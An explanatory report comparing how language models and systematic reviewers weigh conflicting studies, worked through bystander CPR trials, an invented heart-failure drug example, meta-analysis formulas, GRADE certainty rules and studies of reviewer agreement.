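# Can Language Models Weigh Conflicting Evidence the Way Systematic Reviewers Do?

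## What does it mean to weigh conflicting evidence?

Weighing evidence means deciding how much each source should affect a conclusion. This is a problem wherever studies of the same question disagree. Medicine has the most developed procedure for it, the systematic review, which gathers all the research on one question by a stated method, appraises it and draws a conclusion. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools several studies' results into one estimate. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and research assistants, now answer the same kind of question from whatever documents a search finds.

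A first-aid question shows why weighing conflicting evidence is difficult. When an untrained bystander calls the emergency services about someone in cardiac arrest, should the dispatcher tell the caller to press on the chest without stopping, or to pause after every 15 compressions for two rescue breaths? In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave a language model this question and three randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. The model answered "no difference", citing similar survival with both methods in all three trials.

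*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation* (Hallstrom, Cobb and colleagues, 2000) reports the first trial, which took place in Seattle. Rea and colleagues ran the second in Washington State and London, and NEJM Clinician reports the results. Svensson and colleagues ran the third in Sweden, and Orkin (2013) tabulates the figures in *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown*.

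| Trial | Survived, compressions only | Survived, with rescue breaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hallstrom, 2000 | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rea, 2010 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Svensson, 2010 (at 30 days) | 8.7% | 7.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily produce gaps of that size. But Cochrane's *Continuous chest compression versus interrupted chest compression for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2017) pooled the trials and concluded that continuous compressions save more people, 14% against 11.6%. (Cochrane is a non-profit whose volunteer authors write systematic reviews of health care.) The risk ratio, which is the survival rate with continuous compressions divided by the rate with interrupted ones, was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.46. The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

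### Votes, prominence and weight

Vote counting settles a question by the number of studies on each side. For the CPR trials, the answer depends on what counts as a vote. None of the three trials found a significant difference, so counting by significance favors "no difference", but survival was higher with continuous compressions in all three, so counting by direction favors continuous compressions.

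The first tally rests on a misreading of "not significant," though it is tempting because it uses the trials' own headline findings. According to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), a finding of "no effect" needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. The interval from Svensson's trial is far too wide for that. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) gives it as 1.2 percentage points worse to 4.6 points better. That range includes no benefit, but also nearly twice the benefit that the pooled result suggests.

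The trials were also too small. According to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), Rea and colleagues planned theirs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points. If the true difference is 2.4 points, the pooled figure, a trial of that size has only about an even chance of reaching significance. Washington University Emergency Medicine also records that Svensson and colleagues cut their recruitment target from 2,213 patients per group to 1,000 after practical difficulties and a change in American guidelines. When each study is more likely than not to miss a real effect, adding studies makes vote counting by significance more likely to give the wrong verdict, because it becomes more certain that most of the studies will have missed the effect.

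Trusting the most prominent source doesn't resolve the conflict either, because readers can disagree about which source that is. All three trials appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the journal's reputation is no help in choosing between them. Rea's trial is the largest, and its headline result was no significant difference. A reader who prefers meta-analyses might pick one published in the *Lancet* in 2010 and appraised by Washington University Emergency Medicine, which found a benefit (risk ratio 1.22). A reader who prefers recent work might pick *Meta-Analysis of Chest Compression-Only Versus Conventional Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation by Bystanders* (Bielski, Smereka and Chmielewski, 2023), which found no significant differences. Size does matter, because a larger trial estimates the effect more precisely, but a reviewer can take that precision into account without letting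 one trial decide the question.

That leaves source weighting, which means letting each source change the conclusion as much as its results warrant. Cochrane's reviewers did this by pooling, which gives more precise trials more influence. They then rated the certainty of the result with GRADE, the most widely used system for such ratings. The general logic applies well beyond clinical trials and can be stated exactly using probability theory.

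### Likelihood ratios

Start with a prior, which is what a person or a model believes before seeing the evidence at hand, and express it as odds. Even odds, 1 to 1, correspond to 50% belief. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

**odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio**

**likelihood ratio = chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if the claim is false**

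How much a report should change your belief in a claim depends on how much more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a source reports that a drug works for 75% of the drugs that do work and 25% of those that don't. Its positive report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises even odds to 3 to 1, a 75% probability that the drug works. A source that reports that every drug works has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its reports shouldn't change anyone's belief, even if 90% of drugs work and the source is therefore right 90% of the time.

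The same method works for the CPR trials. One claim is that continuous compressions raise survival by a fifth (a risk ratio of 1.2), and the other is that they make no difference (a risk ratio of 1). A rough calculation from the survival figures gives likelihood ratios in favour of the first claim of about 2.2 for Hallstrom's trial, 1.5 for Rea's and 1.9 for Svensson's. Each is weak evidence alone, but their product is a little over 6, which raises the probability of the first claim from 50% to about 86% if the two claims start out equally likely. Rea's trial is the largest but has the smallest likelihood ratio, because its risk ratio of about 1.14 falls between the two claims.

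That 86% somewhat overstates the case for the treatment. The figure of 1.2 is close to the value that fits the data best, so 6 to 1 is roughly the strongest support these trials can give any single claim about the size of the benefit. The result also depends on the prior. A 2019 overview of meta-analyses, *Interventions to improve cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, reports that few interventions improve survival to hospital discharge, and cautions that benefits whose confidence intervals reach down to about 1.00 may be negligible or absent. Someone who started at 20% belief because of that record would end at about 61%. Two careful people can therefore weigh the same trials identically and still disagree because their priors differ.

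### Independence

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources are independent, that is, if they rest on separate observations and do not copy one another. Suppose two reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, the first report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75% belief, and an independent second report raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second report copies the first, belief should stay at 75%, because once the first report exists, the copy would appear whether the claim was true or false, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.

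Partial copying falls in between. Suppose the second source copies the first report half the time and investigates independently the other half. Given the first report, the chance that the second matches it is 87.5% if the claim is true and 62.5% if it is false. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and raises belief in the claim from 75% to about 81%. Similarly, reprinting a story adds evidence only if the editor checks it first.

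Treating reports that share a source as independent can reverse a conclusion. Suppose three reports favour a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and one better study counts against it by a factor of 10. Starting from even odds, if the three reports are independent, the odds are 27 to 10 in favour, or a 73% probability that the claim is true. If all three trace back to one press release, the odds are 3 to 10, or 23%. The text of the documents is the same in both cases, except perhaps for a line about where each got its information.

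In the CPR literature, separate papers sometimes report the same evidence. The *Lancet* meta-analysis and the Cochrane review of bystander CPR pool the same three trials, so a reader who finds both has no more trial evidence than a reader who finds one. Orkin traced the studies behind the 2010 American and European resuscitation guidelines, noticed that two of the papers came from one Belgian data set, and kept only the later paper. Copying can also spread errors. Orkin's table lists 32 survivors among the 240 patients given compressions alone in Hallstrom's trial, but the trial's own rate of 14.6% implies 35. Anyone who copies the 32 repeats the error without adding data from new patients.

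Citation counts have the same weakness, and others. Authors cite a paper because it is old enough to be well known, bears on their topic, or makes a claim they want to attack, and none of these reasons depends much on whether its result is true. In Orkin's tally, the three studies that both sets of guidelines cited directly were all observational. The researchers recorded what bystanders did rather than assigning it, so differences between the patients could be mistaken for differences between the treatments. Only the European guidelines cited the two randomised trials of 2010. Neither set cited Hallstrom's trial directly; it was included only through reviews they cited. Ranking the studies by direct citations would put three weaker designs above all three randomised trials. Timing probably explains part of this, since Rea's trial appeared only in July 2010, but a citation count alone cannot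 correct for that.

### How a language model answers from documents

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it retains some of that content as a kind of prior. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. Polzak and colleagues skipped the search and gave the model the reviewers' own source studies, as full text or abstracts. Each study came with its title, PubMed ID and, where available, date. The model had to write a rationale and then choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. When the studies were too long for a single input, the model processed them in pieces and revised its answer as it went.

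No one programmed a step in this process that assigns each document a weight. Any weighting happens inside the network, through billions of numbers adjusted during training. The model's prior complicates this further, because the training data may have included the Cochrane review or news stories about it. If a search then retrieves the same review, the document partly repeats information that already shaped the prior, so ideally it should count for less.

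Calibration is one of the measures this report uses repeatedly to judge how well evidence is weighed. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true. Of all the claims to which a calibrated model gives 90%, about nine in ten are true. The reader who mistakes a copy for an independent report will say 90% when 75% is right, and over many such cases will be visibly overconfident. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives every drug the average success rate of all drugs is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which drugs work.

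Kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 trials and each rates 80 of them as sound. They would agree on about 68 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (80 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.38, so 80% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. A high kappa does not show that either rater is right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

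Scalable oversight methods are ways for people to supervise AI work that they could not fully check unaided. Evidence synthesis is a natural case for them. Polzak and colleagues cite an average of 67 weeks for a systematic review, so someone who asks an AI research assistant for a same-day answer will not redo the review to check it.

### The right answer and the right reasons

We can ask whether a model reaches the reviewers' answers and whether it reaches them for the right reasons. A model can reach the same answers for the wrong reasons more easily than one might expect.

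The 2025 preprint of *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* also tested models on whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. As with the CPR question, there were three trials, and none found a significant difference in its main analysis. This time the reviewers concluded "no difference", and 16 of 24 models agreed. A model that only counted non-significant trials would get this question right and the CPR question wrong. A third question was about deaths after adding surgery to chemoradiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus. Both trials found significantly higher mortality with surgery, and 21 of 24 models answered correctly. Vote counting, trusting either trial and proper weighting all give the same answer to that question, so we can infer almost nothing from a correct answer about how the model reached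 it.

The reviewers' answer is itself a judgement. Cochrane rated the evidence on survival to discharge after bystander CPR as high quality. ILCOR, which considered two of the three trials alongside observational studies, rated its evidence on survival low to very low, though it still strongly recommended that dispatchers give compression-only instructions for adults. Bielski and colleagues also found no significant difference. A well-informed doctor could therefore defend some doubt about the benefit. The model's answer of "no difference" is harder to defend, because its stated reason was that the three trials had similar survival rates, which leaves out the pooled result on which the reviewers' conclusion depended.

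Researchers can answer the first question by comparing the model's answers with the reviewers' conclusions. To answer the second, they need to change one feature of the documents at a time, for instance by adding a duplicate of a report, and record whether the model's answer changes.

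## How do systematic reviewers turn conflicting studies into one conclusion?

Systematic reviewers do most of their work before they pool any results. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) open *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, with the heading "Do not start here!" They warn that a pooled result can mislead badly unless reviewers have first settled the question, decided which studies qualify, found them, extracted the right data and considered each study's risk of bias.

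### Question, search and data

Reviewers write the question in a fixed form called PICO, for population, intervention, comparison and outcome, which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. For the CPR question, the population is adults in cardiac arrest outside hospital, the intervention is continuous compressions by a bystander, the comparison is compressions with rescue breaths, and the outcome is survival to discharge. A trial in which paramedics do the compressions answers a different question. A PICO question can also be broad. Deeks and colleagues say that a meta-analysis can mix apples and oranges, a common objection to the method, if the question is about fruit, such as the average effect of a whole class of drugs.

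The reviewers then write a protocol, a plan that fixes the eligibility criteria, outcomes and analyses before they see the results. Without one, they could keep dividing the trials by age, dose, country and so on until some division showed a difference by chance. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, recommend no more than about three such subgroup hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. In one of their examples, reviewers studying when to start HIV drugs in people with tuberculosis predicted that early treatment would do worse in patients with few immune cells. The data suggested the opposite, and because the prediction was on record, nobody could claim to have expected that. The protocol is an imperfect safeguard because reviewers often know some of the trials' results when they draft it.

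Reviewers search bibliographic databases and sometimes trial registers, regulators' files and journals in other languages. In a review of one class of drugs for chronic hives, 24 of the 34 trials were reported in Chinese. Reviewers check what they find against the eligibility criteria and group all reports of the same study together, so that each study counts once.

From each study the reviewers extract an estimate of the effect and its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move that estimate. Take an invented trial of a drug meant to keep people with heart failure out of hospital. Of 1,000 patients on the drug, 95 are admitted, against 119 of 1,000 on placebo. The risk ratio is 9.5% ÷ 11.9%, or 0.80. Reviewers work with its natural logarithm, because on that scale halving a risk and doubling it are equally far from no effect. The standard error of the logarithm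 is

**SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂)**

where a and c are the numbers admitted in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Here it comes to 0.13. Mistakes at this stage can look like scientific disagreement. If someone enters a standard error where the software expects a standard deviation, the study's confidence interval becomes far too narrow and it seems to contradict the others. When results conflict severely, Deeks and colleagues therefore tell reviewers to check the data entry first.

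### Studies that never appear

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when researchers, journals or companies leave studies unpublished because of their results. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials were presented as positive, although the FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 registered trials positive.

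Reviewers have to find unpublished studies or infer that they exist, because no method of weighing the published ones can recover them. For the antidepressant reboxetine, reviewers obtained the manufacturer's unpublished data and found that the published trials had overstated the benefit over placebo by as much as 115%.

When reviewers can't get missing data, they look for indirect signs of it in a funnel plot. Each study is a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical. Large studies should cluster near the pooled effect at the top, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides at the bottom. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing from the plot, publication bias is one explanation. Another is that small studies may get better results because their conduct is more biased or because the treatment is delivered more faithfully. Statistical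 tests for asymmetry need at least ten studies, and even then they produce false alarms and misses.

### Risk of bias, domain by domain

Cochrane defines bias as systematic error, which means that repeating the same study many times would still give the wrong answer on average. Enrolling more patients reduces imprecision, which comes from random error, but it doesn't reduce bias. A very large biased trial therefore gives an answer that is precise but wrong.

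For randomised trials, Cochrane's current tool is RoB 2. Reviewers use it to judge five domains separately.

| RoB 2 domain | An example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | Staff can foresee the next assignment and steer healthier patients into one group |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Doctors who know which patients lack the new drug give them extra care |
| Missing outcome data | Patients who are doing badly drop out of one group |
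| Measurement of the outcome | An assessor who knows the treatment scores symptoms more kindly |
| Selective reporting | The authors measure pain at five times and report the best one |

In each domain, the reviewers answer a set of factual "signalling questions", and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating. They repeat this for each outcome, because the same flaw can matter for one outcome and not for another. For example, an unblinded assessor, who knows which treatment each patient had, can bias a quality-of-life score but is very unlikely to misjudge whether a patient has died.

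Guyatt and colleagues value this logic but find RoB 2 complex and hard to apply, and they cite studies in which raters using it often disagreed. They suggest a simpler alternative, ROBUST-RCT, which has six core items. For each item, reviewers note whether the trial had the safeguard, then judge whether its absence was likely to matter. For example, the lack of patient blinding makes no difference in a trial of newborns.

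Reviewers must still decide how many flaws make a whole trial "high risk", and they choose different thresholds. A review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding in intensive care required one high-risk item, a review of red meat required two of seven, and a review of antipsychotics and fractures required three of eight. Guyatt and colleagues think a threshold of one or two is reasonable and a higher one is questionable, but they concede that no one can settle the matter, because it depends on the question "how often does risk of bias actually result in bias?" They expect that nobody will ever know the answer.

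### Pooling the results

For each study i, let yᵢ be the log risk ratio and SEᵢ its standard error. The usual method weights each study by the inverse of its variance:

**weight: wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ²**

**pooled estimate: M = Σwᵢyᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ**

**standard error of M = 1 ÷ √Σwᵢ**

These weights give the pooled estimate the smallest possible standard error. Halving a study's standard error, which takes about four times as many patients, quadruples its weight.

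Suppose three blinded trials of the heart failure drug find risk ratios of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.85. All three confidence intervals include 1, so counting votes by significance gives three votes for "no effect" and none against. The trials' weights are 59.2, 51.0 and 69.4. The weighted average of the logs of their risk ratios is −0.207, which converts back to a risk ratio of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.94. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a pooled result at least this far from 1 about six times in a thousand.

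A small, unblinded fourth trial then turns up, with a risk ratio of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.20. Its doctors knew which patients were taking the drug, and doctors who believed the drug worked may have been slower to admit those patients to hospital.

| Trial | Risk ratio (95% interval) | SE of log | Share, three trials | Share, four trials, fixed effect | Share, four trials, random effects |
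|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded A | 0.80 (0.62–1.03) | 0.13 | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Blinded B | 0.78 (0.59–1.03) | 0.14 | 28% | 25% | 26% |
| Blinded C | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) | 0.12 | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Unblinded | 0.50 (0.34–0.74) | 0.20 | – | 12% | 16% |
| **Pooled** | | | **0.81 (0.70–0.94)** | **0.77 (0.67–0.88)** | **0.75 (0.62–0.90)** |

The formulas above belong to a fixed-effect analysis, in which reviewers normally assume that every trial estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. They can check that assumption with Cochran's Q, which adds up the weighted squared distances from the pooled estimate, and with I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

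**Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)²**

**I² = 100% × (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q, or 0 if that is negative**

where k is the number of studies. If only chance were at work, Q would average k − 1. For the three blinded trials it is 0.24, well below 2, so I² is 0%. With the unblinded trial included, Q is 5.43 against an expected 3, and I² is 45%. The unblinded trial alone contributes 4.55 of the 5.43. Even so, the formal test for heterogeneity (real differences between the studies' effects) gives a P value of 0.14, which most people would call non-significant. Deeks and colleagues caution that this test has little power with few studies, so a non-significant result must not count as evidence that the studies agree.

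I² depends on the size of the trials as well as on how far apart their effects are, so a high I² doesn't necessarily mean the effects are far apart. If the four trials kept their risk ratios but each had four times as many patients, I² would rise to 86%.

In a random-effects analysis, reviewers assume that the true effect itself varies from study to study, and they estimate the average. They first estimate the variance of the true effects, τ² (tau-squared). The simplest formula is DerSimonian and Laird's:

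**τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² ÷ Σwᵢ), or 0 if that is negative**

Each study's new weight, as Cochrane (2022) teaches it in training slides, is

**new weight = 1 ÷ (SEᵢ² + τ²)**

Here τ² is 0.016. Adding it to every study's variance makes the weights more equal, so the unblinded trial's share rises from 12% to 16%. (RevMan, Cochrane's review software, now defaults to a different estimator, REML, which gives an I² of about 34% and a share of 15%.) The shift is statistically sound if effects really vary between settings, because each study then samples only one setting, however large the study is. But small trials are often the flawed ones, or the ones published because their results were striking. In that case, Deeks and colleagues note, the random-effects analysis makes the bias worse.

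The random-effects interval in the table is calculated as if τ² were known, although four trials can barely determine it. RevMan prompts reviewers to use a correction by Hartung, Knapp, Sidik and Jonkman when there are more than two studies and τ² is above zero. With that correction and REML, the interval becomes 0.54 to 1.04. Although the fourth trial is the most favourable, adding it makes a clear benefit uncertain, because its disagreement with the others now counts as evidence that the drug's effect varies widely.

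There is no universal rule for choosing between the two kinds of analysis. Deeks and colleagues suggest planning both and say reviewers should never choose based on the test for heterogeneity.

### Precision is not quality

These formulas don't account for how well a trial was run. The unblinded trial got little weight because it was small. If it had been just as flawed but large, with a standard error of 0.08, it would have taken 47% of the weight in the fixed-effect analysis and pulled the pooled risk ratio down to 0.65. A random-effects analysis doesn't fix this. The average is correct only if the studies' biases cancel out, which Deeks and colleagues think is unlikely.

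Reviewers therefore account for study quality in other ways. They can exclude some kinds of study from the start, for instance by admitting only randomised trials. They can also run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation under a different reasonable choice. Leaving out the unblinded trial changes the fixed-effect result from 0.77 to 0.81, so the drug still appears to work, but less well. Reviewers should generally avoid dropping a study because its result looks odd. Almost any study differs from the rest in some respect, so anyone who dislikes a result can find an excuse to remove it. Finally, reviewers can rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence.

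### Rating certainty with GRADE

GRADE has four levels (high, moderate, low and very low), and reviewers rate each outcome separately. The rules below come from Core GRADE, a simplified version that a group of GRADE methodologists published as their own proposal in the *BMJ* in 2025. The GRADE working group's official source is the GRADE Book. Cochrane (2025) reported its launch, along with major changes in method.

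Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that no adjustment removes. Reviewers can then lower the rating for imprecision, risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias.

Before applying any of these, reviewers must state which claim they are rating their certainty in. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two main choices. Reviewers can rate their certainty that the treatment has any effect at all, or that its effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change patients would consider important. The second choice requires absolute numbers. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers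 get these by applying the risk ratio to the risk without treatment. If 120 of every 1,000 heart failure patients would be admitted to hospital without the drug, a risk ratio of 0.81 means 22 fewer admissions, with an interval from 7 fewer to 36 fewer.

Reviewers rate down for **imprecision** if the confidence interval crosses their chosen threshold. The interval of 7 to 36 fewer admissions excludes zero, so they would not rate down their certainty that the drug has some effect. If 10 fewer admissions per 1,000 were the smallest benefit that mattered to patients, the interval would cross that threshold, and certainty in an important benefit would drop to moderate. Reviewers can rate down two levels for a very wide interval. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so the data were compatible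 with both important benefit and important harm. Guyatt and colleagues also distrust very large effects from small samples. When the relative reduction in risk exceeds about 30 to 40%, they check whether the trials together enrolled as many people as a single well-planned trial would need.

The choice of threshold also affects how the CPR evidence is rated. If 11.6% of people survive with rescue breaths, Cochrane's interval for the risk ratio, 1.01 to 1.46, corresponds to 0.1 to 5.3 extra survivors per 100 with continuous compressions. Under the Core GRADE rule, the evidence can be rated "high" for the claim that continuous compressions help at all, but not for the claim that they save at least one more person per 100.

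Reviewers handle trials at high risk of bias according to how much weight those trials carry in the pooled result. If the high-risk trials carry more than roughly 55 to 65% of the weight, reviewers pool all the trials and lower their rating of the certainty of the evidence. If the low-risk trials carry at least 35 to 45%, reviewers compare the results of the two groups. They use only the low-risk trials if the results differ substantially and all the trials if the results are similar, and in both cases they do not lower the rating for risk of bias.

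In the heart failure example, the blinded trials carry more than 80% of the weight. Their pooled risk ratio is 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the unblinded trial, and a test of the difference gives a P value of about 0.02. The reviewers should therefore drop the unblinded trial and report 0.81. Guyatt and colleagues describe a real review of steroids for pneumonia in which the reviewers also relied on the sound trials. Those trials showed hospital stays one day shorter, while the flawed ones showed stays 4.4 days shorter.

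Under this rule, reviewers can keep one trial and exclude another with the same flaw. If the unblinded trial's risk ratio had been 0.65, its difference from the blinded trials could easily have been chance, and reviewers might well have kept it. Guyatt and colleagues defend this by arguing that a trial that lacked a safeguard may still have produced an accurate result, and that agreement with better trials suggests it did. That is reasonable when the better trials are precise, but when they are few and small, their estimates can be so uncertain that even a biased trial agrees with them.

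The rule for dominant flawed trials has a different weakness, which is that a lower certainty rating warns readers to trust a result less without showing how far off it is likely to be. A review of the antibiotic azithromycin for gum disease included four trials. The only sound one enrolled 28 people, carried 15% of the weight and found slightly more bleeding with the drug, with a very wide confidence interval. The reviewers pooled all four, reported a clear reduction in bleeding and rated the certainty down. Sometimes reviewers can at least work out the likely direction of the bias. Doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame it for symptoms, which would have made the malaria drug primaquine look worse in unblinded trials. Those trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers saw no reason to rate the certainty down.

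**Inconsistency.** Reviewers look at how far apart the studies' estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether they fall on the same side of the threshold. They give less weight to I². Guyatt and colleagues say that inconsistency is seldom serious when I² is below 30%, but that a high value may mean little. In a meta-analysis of pain relief after knee replacement, I² was 95%, yet 12 of 13 trials favoured the treatment, so the inconsistency is no reason to doubt that it had some effect. The inconsistency does matter if the claim is that the treatment reduced pain by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, because five of the trials fell short of that. The three blinded heart failure trials raise no concern on any of these criteria.

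**Indirectness.** The patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the studies may differ from those in the question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody drugs for covid-19. Good trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that these drugs saved lives. Then the virus's spike protein changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised the new variants poorly. The trials had become very indirect evidence about patients infected with those variants. A more common problem is a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test that stands in for the illness patients care about. Ordinary differences in age or sex usually don't justify rating down, because relative effects seldom vary much with them. In the invented trials, the patients and outcome match the question.

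Reviewers classify **publication bias** as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and rate the evidence down only if they strongly suspect it. Small, industry-funded trials are the classic warning sign. For example, a review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 trials, all sponsored by industry and none with more than 234 participants. The heart failure drug has only three trials, too few for a funnel plot, so reviewers would have to consider who funded them and whether trial registers list others that never reported results. If neither raised suspicion, they would not rate the evidence down.

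The reviewers therefore have high certainty that the drug reduces admissions, and moderate certainty that it prevents at least 10 per 1,000. In GRADE's standard wording, they would write that the drug "reduces" admissions and "likely" has an important benefit. If certainty were low, they would replace "likely" with "may", and if it were very low, they would say only that they are very uncertain.

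Reviewers can also rate non-randomised evidence up. Under Core GRADE, a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 can justify raising the rating by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can justify two, provided that the studies are otherwise sound, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects so large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, and people acted on that evidence without a randomised trial. A dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect, can also support rating up, but it can mislead reviewers. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee drinking, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* includes a third reason from standard GRADE, which applies when any remaining differences between the groups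 would probably have hidden the effect rather than created it.

### Putting quality into the weights

Under GRADE, reviewers either pool a flawed trial at full weight or exclude it. The likelihood ratios in the previous section suggest giving it less weight instead. A flaw makes a favourable report more likely even when the treatment does nothing, so the report should still shift the conclusion, but by less than a report from a sound trial would.

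Statisticians have built models that work this way. In a bias-adjusted meta-analysis, reviewers estimate how far each study's flaws have shifted its result, subtract that shift, and add their uncertainty about it to the study's variance:

**adjusted result = yᵢ − expected bias**

**adjusted weight = 1 ÷ (SEᵢ² + variance of the bias)**

Suppose the reviewers judge that the lack of blinding made the fourth trial's risk ratio about 20% too low, and their uncertainty about this bias has a standard deviation of 0.20 on the log scale. Correcting for the bias raises the trial's risk ratio from 0.50 to 0.63, and the added uncertainty reduces its share of the fixed-effect weight from 12% to 6.5%. The pooled risk ratio is then 0.80 (0.69 to 0.92).

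A quality-effects model needs less information. Reviewers score each study from 0 to 1, and the model shifts weight from the weaker studies to the better ones. In the simplest version, scoring the unblinded trial at 0.5 and the others at 1 also gives it 6.5% of the weight. But the trial's own result stays at 0.50, so the pooled estimate is 0.79. Giving a biased study less weight reduces its effect on the pooled estimate but doesn't correct its bias. A single score also doesn't show the direction of the bias, so a trial that exaggerates the benefit and one that hides it could both score 0.5.

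Most reviewers use neither model. The four widely used methods that Deeks and colleagues list for yes-or-no outcomes all compute weights from the trials' numerical results alone. The main difficulty with the alternatives is finding a basis for the corrections. Reviewers can't say with much confidence that a particular unblinded trial is off by 20% if nobody knows how often a flaw produces bias. Reviewers who struggle to agree on whether a trial is at high risk of bias would have to agree on a number, and readers of the pooled estimate could no longer see that the number was a judgement. A GRADE rating is cruder, but a reader who disagrees with it can change the rating and keep the estimate.

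The corrections also affect the conclusion most when they are hardest to defend. In the heart failure example, the pooled result would stay between 0.79 and 0.81 if reviewers assumed that the unblinded trial's risk ratio was anywhere from 10% to 40% too low, because the sound trials carry most of the weight. In the azithromycin review, the flawed trials carried 85% of the weight, so any correction the reviewers assumed would have largely determined their conclusion.

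## How consistent and how accurate are the reviewers' own judgements?

Two reviewers can apply the same rules to the same trials and reach different ratings, and even when they agree, they can both be wrong. Anyone who scores a language model against a published review needs to know how often each happens.

### Agreement on GRADE ratings

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, measured agreement between reviewers on three large reviews from their own research centre, which covered bronchiolitis (a lung infection in infants), tears of the shoulder's rotator cuff, and pain relief after hip fracture. For each review, two experienced reviewers independently rated 24 to 51 bodies of evidence. The table gives kappa, or the percentage of matching ratings where kappa could not be calculated because a rater gave every item the same rating.

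| Judgement | Bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff | Hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The raters generally called results inconsistent when I² was above 50% and consistent when it was below 20%, and this rule of thumb probably explains the high figures for consistency. Precision was harder to judge because raters must decide how large an effect has to be to matter, and some fields have no accepted threshold. Some outcomes also had no meta-analysis, and so no pooled confidence interval to judge. The raters also disagreed about when to use the lowest rating. Some gave "low" whenever at least one study existed and kept "very low" for outcomes with no evidence.

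Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, reported much better agreement. Their raters were 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, each person rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group members.

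Part of the gap between the two studies seems to be statistical. Mustafa and colleagues' figures appear to describe the average of two people's ratings, which is more reliable than one person's rating because individual errors partly cancel. The standard formula is

**reliability of the average of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

where r is the reliability of a single rater. Working backwards, 0.66 for two raters implies 0.49 for one, and 0.72 implies 0.56. The formula then predicts 0.74 and 0.79 for three raters, and Mustafa and colleagues report 0.74 and 0.80. On this reading, one trained rater agrees with another at about 0.5, which is closer to Hartling's 0.44 than the headline numbers suggest. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, found a similar 0.56 among 13 professional reviewers who had done a calibration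 exercise.

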